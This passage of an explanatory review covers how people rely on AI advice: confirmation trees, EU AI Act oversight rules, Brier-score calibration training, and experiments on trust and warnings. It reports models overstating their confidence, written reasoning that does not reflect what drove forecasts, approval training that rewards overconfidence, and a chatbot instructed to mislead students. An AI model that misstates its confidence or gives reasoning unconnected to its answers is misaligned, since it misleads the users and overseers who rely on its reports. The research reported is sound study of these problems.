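Berger and colleagues compared the tree with AI as an adviser in 10 existing datasets. These contain 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate in all 10, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (4.45 on average). It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with AI that explained its advice, and worse in three. All three involved detecting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of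 the time, so a second person's judgement was little better than chance.

The difference comes from cases where the first person and the model disagree. Out of every 100 cases, the approximate figures are:

| Who is right | Cases | Final answer right with AI as adviser | Final answer right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| The first person | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 34 | 17 | 21 |

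People who received advice usually kept their own answer. When they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the model 71% of the time when it was right. The tree rejected only 47% of the model's errors, compared with 80% for people who received advice. It therefore reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, which improves overall accuracy because the model was right in 77% of all cases.

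By these averages, simply accepting the model's answer every time would also have been right in 21 of the 34 disagreements. A formula in the paper shows when the tree should beat the model alone. If each person is right with probability p, the model is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

pa + p²(1 − a) + p(1 − p)a

The first term covers cases where the first person and the model are both right, and the other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. If p = 0.7 and a = 0.8, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, slightly more often than the model. If a = 0.95, the tree is right only 88.9% of the time, because two less accurate people can outvote the model. With p = 0.7, the tree beats the model alone only when a is below about 0.84. An organisation whose model is more accurate than that would need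 another reason to use the tree, such as wanting a person to be accountable for each decision.

The tree also takes more human time. The second person judged 22% of cases in the easiest dataset and 49% in the hardest, so 100 cases took 122 to 149 human judgements instead of 100. Berger and colleagues suggest saving expensive experts for this second role. That makes sense, because a skilled second person raised accuracy a great deal, and with a poor one the tree did worse than giving the first person the model's advice.

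Berger and colleagues calculated the tree's results by combining answers that people had given separately without AI, so nobody in these studies worked with the tree itself. At work, a second person would know that a case had reached them because of a disagreement, and might guess which answer came from the model. The tree also used more human judgements than the advice condition did, so some of its advantage may come from consulting another person. A trial that gave both methods the same staff time would settle whether it does.

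When forecasts are numbers or probabilities, the person and the model rarely agree exactly. Averaging their independent forecasts, as described earlier, uses the same principle without a second person.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the law calls automation bias.

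The duty therefore concerns awareness, and a provider could fulfil it even if overseers went on approving every output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the law names. They argue that it is awkward to place this duty on the provider, because over-reliance happens in the organisation that uses the system and depends partly on how that organisation arranges the work. The organisation has a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary skills. Enforcement would also be difficult, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system often requires knowing what the right decision was.

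Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Unlike the confirmation tree, this rule requires two people whenever it applies, and they confirm the system's answer without having to form their own first.

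These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the law and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. By October 2026, only one of the standards, on quality management, had been published. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and those still in development could do so.

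### Does awareness alone help?

Vicente and Matute tested something close to what the law requires. In their second experiment, half of 198 participants read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. These participants made mistakes on about 17% of the images the AI got wrong, compared with 30% for the others. After the researchers switched the AI off, those who had read the warning made mistakes on about 14% of similar images, while the others repeated the AI's error on about 28%.

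The third experiment, with 243 people, added a group who worked without AI. People who had read the warning still made more mistakes than this group, so the warning reduced the harm from bad advice without removing it. As in the first experiment, the images were easy enough that being sceptical did not hurt performance. Participants also read the warning just before a task that took about 13 minutes, whereas an overseer may use the same system for years.

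By contrast, the title of a randomised trial in *Medical Education*, which *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites, states that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. Both results could be right. Vicente and Matute put their warning on a separate screen that participants had to read before starting, while regular chatbot users may see the same small notice so often that they stop reading it.

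## Can training make trust follow accuracy?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence much closer to its accuracy. People can also learn how much to trust a model, sometimes within minutes, if they find out immediately whether each answer was right. Both kinds of training work less well on unfamiliar material, and most of the experiments on people are too short to show whether the effect lasts.

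### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose an event has a true chance q of happening and a model states a probability p. The model's penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, so the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Both sides expand to p² − 2qp + q. The term q(1 − q) depends only on how unpredictable the event is, so the model can lower its penalty only by moving p towards q. This assumes that the forecast doesn't change q, but in the bank-run example it did.

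Developers often train models to reason with a simpler reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out, this encourages guessing. A wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know", and the model's stated confidence makes no difference. They added a Brier penalty:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a chance s of being right and the model states s as its confidence, the expected reward is s − s(1 − s) = s². The expected reward is therefore highest for the answer most likely to be right, and an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, gets 0. Some proper scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less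 than the 0 for a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a small language model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, maths and science. To calculate calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and averaged the gaps.

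| Reward used in training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Right or wrong, with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

A model would get the 37-point error in the second row if it claimed to be certain every time and was right 63% of the time. The Brier penalty almost eliminated the error on similar questions and roughly halved it on the others, to an average of 21 points. That is still large, so a user can't assume that good calibration in one subject carries over to another.

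### Forecasting models that know more than they state

A model trained to forecast can still overstate its confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a small model trained to forecast news events. When it stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time.

The researchers also trained a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to estimate whether each answer would be right. Its calibration error was 4.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the model's stated confidence. The probe was no better than the stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the stated confidence was informative but too high. Someone with a record of the model's past forecasts could correct much of this by reading "93%" as 70%. That correction might not work on new material,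 though. On questions from a news source outside the training data, the probe's calibration error rose to 14 points.

The model's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to its forecasts. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the model's instructions one at a time. Removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, but in 107 of those the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. A larger version of the model stated nearly the same confidence when the researchers made it answer without reasoning first. The reasoning that readers use to judge a forecast may therefore have had little effect on it.

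### Why approval can reward overconfidence

Developers also train models on human approval by having people compare answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Unlike a proper scoring rule, this may not reward a model for reporting honest probabilities, because people often can't check an answer when they rate it.

Suppose raters can check a share k of a model's answers and score those by the Brier score. On the rest they simply prefer confidence, and their approval is b × p. The model then gets the most approval by stating

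p = q + (1 − k)b ÷ 2k

With b = 0.2, a model whose raters check 80% of answers should overstate probabilities by 2.5 percentage points. If they check only 20%, it should overstate them by 40 points, giving 90% when the true chance is 50%. Forecasts are closer to the 20% case, since nobody knows the outcome when raters judge them.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the overconfident explanations they found, but they tested neither. People prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on their preferences may produce text that is too convincing. It may also be that once a model has given an answer, it continues with whatever text best fits that answer.

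The researchers measured how much of a model's confidence reaches the reader. They took the probability that each of three older models, including GPT-4o, assigned internally to its own answer, then asked people to estimate from the model's explanation how likely the answer was to be right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the useful information in the models' internal probabilities.

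In a second set of experiments, explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence rose or fell accordingly. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers did not become more accurate, because they seldom knew enough to improve on an answer they doubted. Knowing that a forecast is uncertain is more useful to someone who can find other evidence or postpone the decision.

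### Training a model on what its readers conclude

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes training models directly on readers' forecasts. It defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions. The text can use percentages or phrases such as "I am fairly sure", as long as readers end up with the right degree of confidence.

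The training had two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs about the same topic, and a second model summarised them, basing the confidence it gave each claim on how often the claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the summary would give roughly those probabilities. The first model then learned to write such summaries itself.

In the second stage, the model wrote a paragraph about the topic of a trivia question. A simulated reader, built from two other language models, listed the possible answers it found in the paragraph and gave each a probability. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. This is a proper scoring rule for the reader's forecast, so the model did best when its paragraph led the reader to the right probabilities. This use of the logarithm does not reward deliberate errors, because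 a paragraph that leads the reader away from the true answer scores badly.

Band and colleagues compared the resulting model with the same base model trained only to be factually correct. Human readers' forecasts were much better calibrated with the new model and at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the advantage also held on science and biomedical questions. A separate check of individual claims showed the advantage in short biographies, which the model had not been trained to write.

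The experimenters told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer, so the test shows what happens when people defer completely to the text. That is sensible, because many users will have no other information. But the test doesn't show whether calibrated wording helps people with some relevant knowledge decide when to overrule the model.

Later work has mostly applied the idea to models' own stated confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds to the Brier-penalty method with a reward that also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trains stated confidence with a reward modelled on proper scoring rules. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of such methods, also covers MetaFaith and RLMF, which aim to make stated uncertainty agree better with a model's performance.

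Developers can also adjust the wording of an answer after the model writes it. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites an answer's expressions of confidence to match a separate estimate of the model's uncertainty. The best estimate came from sampling several answers and measuring how closely they agreed in meaning. Language models scored how confident the rewritten text sounded, so human readers might respond differently.

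### Does a warm manner stop people checking?

A friendly tone seems to affect whether people accept an answer more than whether they check it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. The chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis for some participants, and gave the others the same answers in a neutral tone. Everyone could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

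The chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to whether people checked other sources. Habit mattered far more, as 82 people visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check.

When the chatbot was wrong, the warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it, which would raise agreement from 50% to 67%, for example. The researchers conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. However, the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it just missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people agree with the chatbot more in general, which would help them whenever it was right. The warm tone also did not significantly reduce people's accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. People rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, so a comparison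 with a colder one might have shown a clearer difference.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidelines for how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. It also wants them to protect people's ability to reason for themselves, and to accept reliance only if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but a student might.

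OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes when a model is uncertain, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The Brier score gives the same order. If "confident" means 90%, "hedged" means 60% and no answer counts as 50%, the penalties are 0.01, 0.16, 0.25, 0.36 and 0.81.

Researchers can test whether models meet both companies' standard for confidence by comparing the models' confidence with their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of commercially available models, found that they were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. The models therefore fell short of the standard, at least as a group.

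Testing for dependence requires following people's behaviour after they use a model. An experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) did this over a few tasks. People who first completed two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, while those who first worked alone chose it for 27.7%, although AI saved no time or effort on these tasks on average. Working alone first did not reduce people's use of AI below that of a control group, so a little unaided practice may not be enough to prevent the habit. To measure whether a model protects users' own reasoning, researchers would also need to test how well people reason without it after months of use.

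### Practice with immediate feedback

People can learn to correct for a model's overconfidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots, along with the AI's confidence. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time, and the experiment took about nine minutes.

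| AI's stated confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Neither too high nor too low | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, when they also accepted 92% of its right answers. Practice reduced over-reliance without making people reject good advice, unlike some of the interface measures in the previous section.

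Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula. If the AI states confidence c, a person judges its chance of being right to be v, where

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The number b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w measures how strongly they respond to its confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60, so people thought the AI was about 65% likely to be right when it stated 50% confidence. After each trial, b changes in proportion to the gap between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and v, the person's estimate of the probability that the AI was right. A wrong answer from the AI therefore lowers their trust nine times as much if they were 90% sure it was right as if they were 10% sure.

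The number w changed in a similar way, but it had to change more when confidence was reversed, because people had to learn that the AI was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was high. In that group, 44% were still doing poorly in the last 20 trials. Their w had fallen to about 0, so they had learned to ignore the AI's confidence but not to trust the AI less when its confidence was high.

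The task was unusually easy to learn because the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so clearly that a perfect learner could have judged 97% of them correctly. The confidence of the older models that Steyvers and colleagues studied was a much weaker guide. If it followed bell curves with the same spread for right and wrong answers, even a perfect learner would judge only about 68% correctly when half the answers were right. Feedback in real use would also be noisier and slower. Nobody tested participants again later or on a different task, so they may have learned only how to interpret one AI's confidence.

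### Seeing a model fail

Another approach is to let people catch a model making mistakes on questions they feel sure about, so that they might be more careful on others. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tests this in an experiment like the one described earlier, with 123 students who all got feedback after each question. When students disagreed with a chatbot that was wrong on all of the first four questions, 56% switched to its answer on the first question, but only 35% did on the fourth.

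The fifth question was one that each student had felt unsure about, and 61% switched to the same chatbot's answer. About 40% would have switched by chance, so guessing explains part of this. Still, knowing that the chatbot had been wrong on all four earlier questions did not fully stop students from following it. When a chatbot had been wrong on two of the four, 80% switched to its answer.

These students had noticed the poor record. On a seven-point scale of how often the chatbot was incorrect, those with the always-wrong version rated it 5.6, while those with the always-right version rated it 3.0. Knowing that a model is unreliable may not help much when people have no answer of their own to fall back on, as is often true of forecasts. The students also couldn't tell whether the chatbot's errors were accidental or the result of instructions to mislead them, which it did have.

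### Courses in forecasting and AI literacy

Teaching people to forecast gives them their own estimate to compare with a model's answer. Over four years of forecasting tournaments, Tetlock, Mellers and their colleagues tested a course that took less than an hour and covered skills such as starting from base rates and averaging several estimates. People who took it had Brier scores 6–11% better than those of untrained forecasters. Participants forecast many different events over months, so the benefit extended beyond the examples in the course.

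Training that lowered Brier scores by 10% would not bring most people level with the best AI. On the ForecastBench index, it would raise an ordinary forecaster from 62.8 to about 64.7, while the best AI systems score 68.8. Trained forecasters would have a little more reason to give their own estimates some weight, but they should still give most of the weight to an AI of that quality. The tournaments measured forecasting skill, not how people use a model's advice, so it is only a reasonable guess that the course would improve that too.

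AI literacy courses address reliance more directly by teaching people how models work and where they fail. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests using them to correct specific misconceptions, such as the belief that a model's explanation accurately reports how it reached its answer. The forecasting model whose reasoning stayed the same when its forecast changed would be a good counterexample. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that one such course helped students better regulate their use of a language model in a science task.

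Other evidence comes from comparing people who already differ in knowledge. In the study of warm and neutral chatbots, people who knew more about AI were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and not detectably less accurate when it was right. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) similarly found that students who used AI effectively on programming tasks tended to have higher programming literacy. The correlation was 0.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation between students.

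Neither correlation shows that a course would produce the same benefit. Programming literacy lets students check an answer directly because it is knowledge of the subject, and a general course about AI can't teach every subject. Knowing about AI can also go with more deference, as it did among the people who gave up a sure dollar because an AI had supposedly predicted their choice. A course for people who use forecasts at work should therefore probably spend less time on how AI works in general and more on the record of the model they use, with practice on past cases whose outcomes are known.
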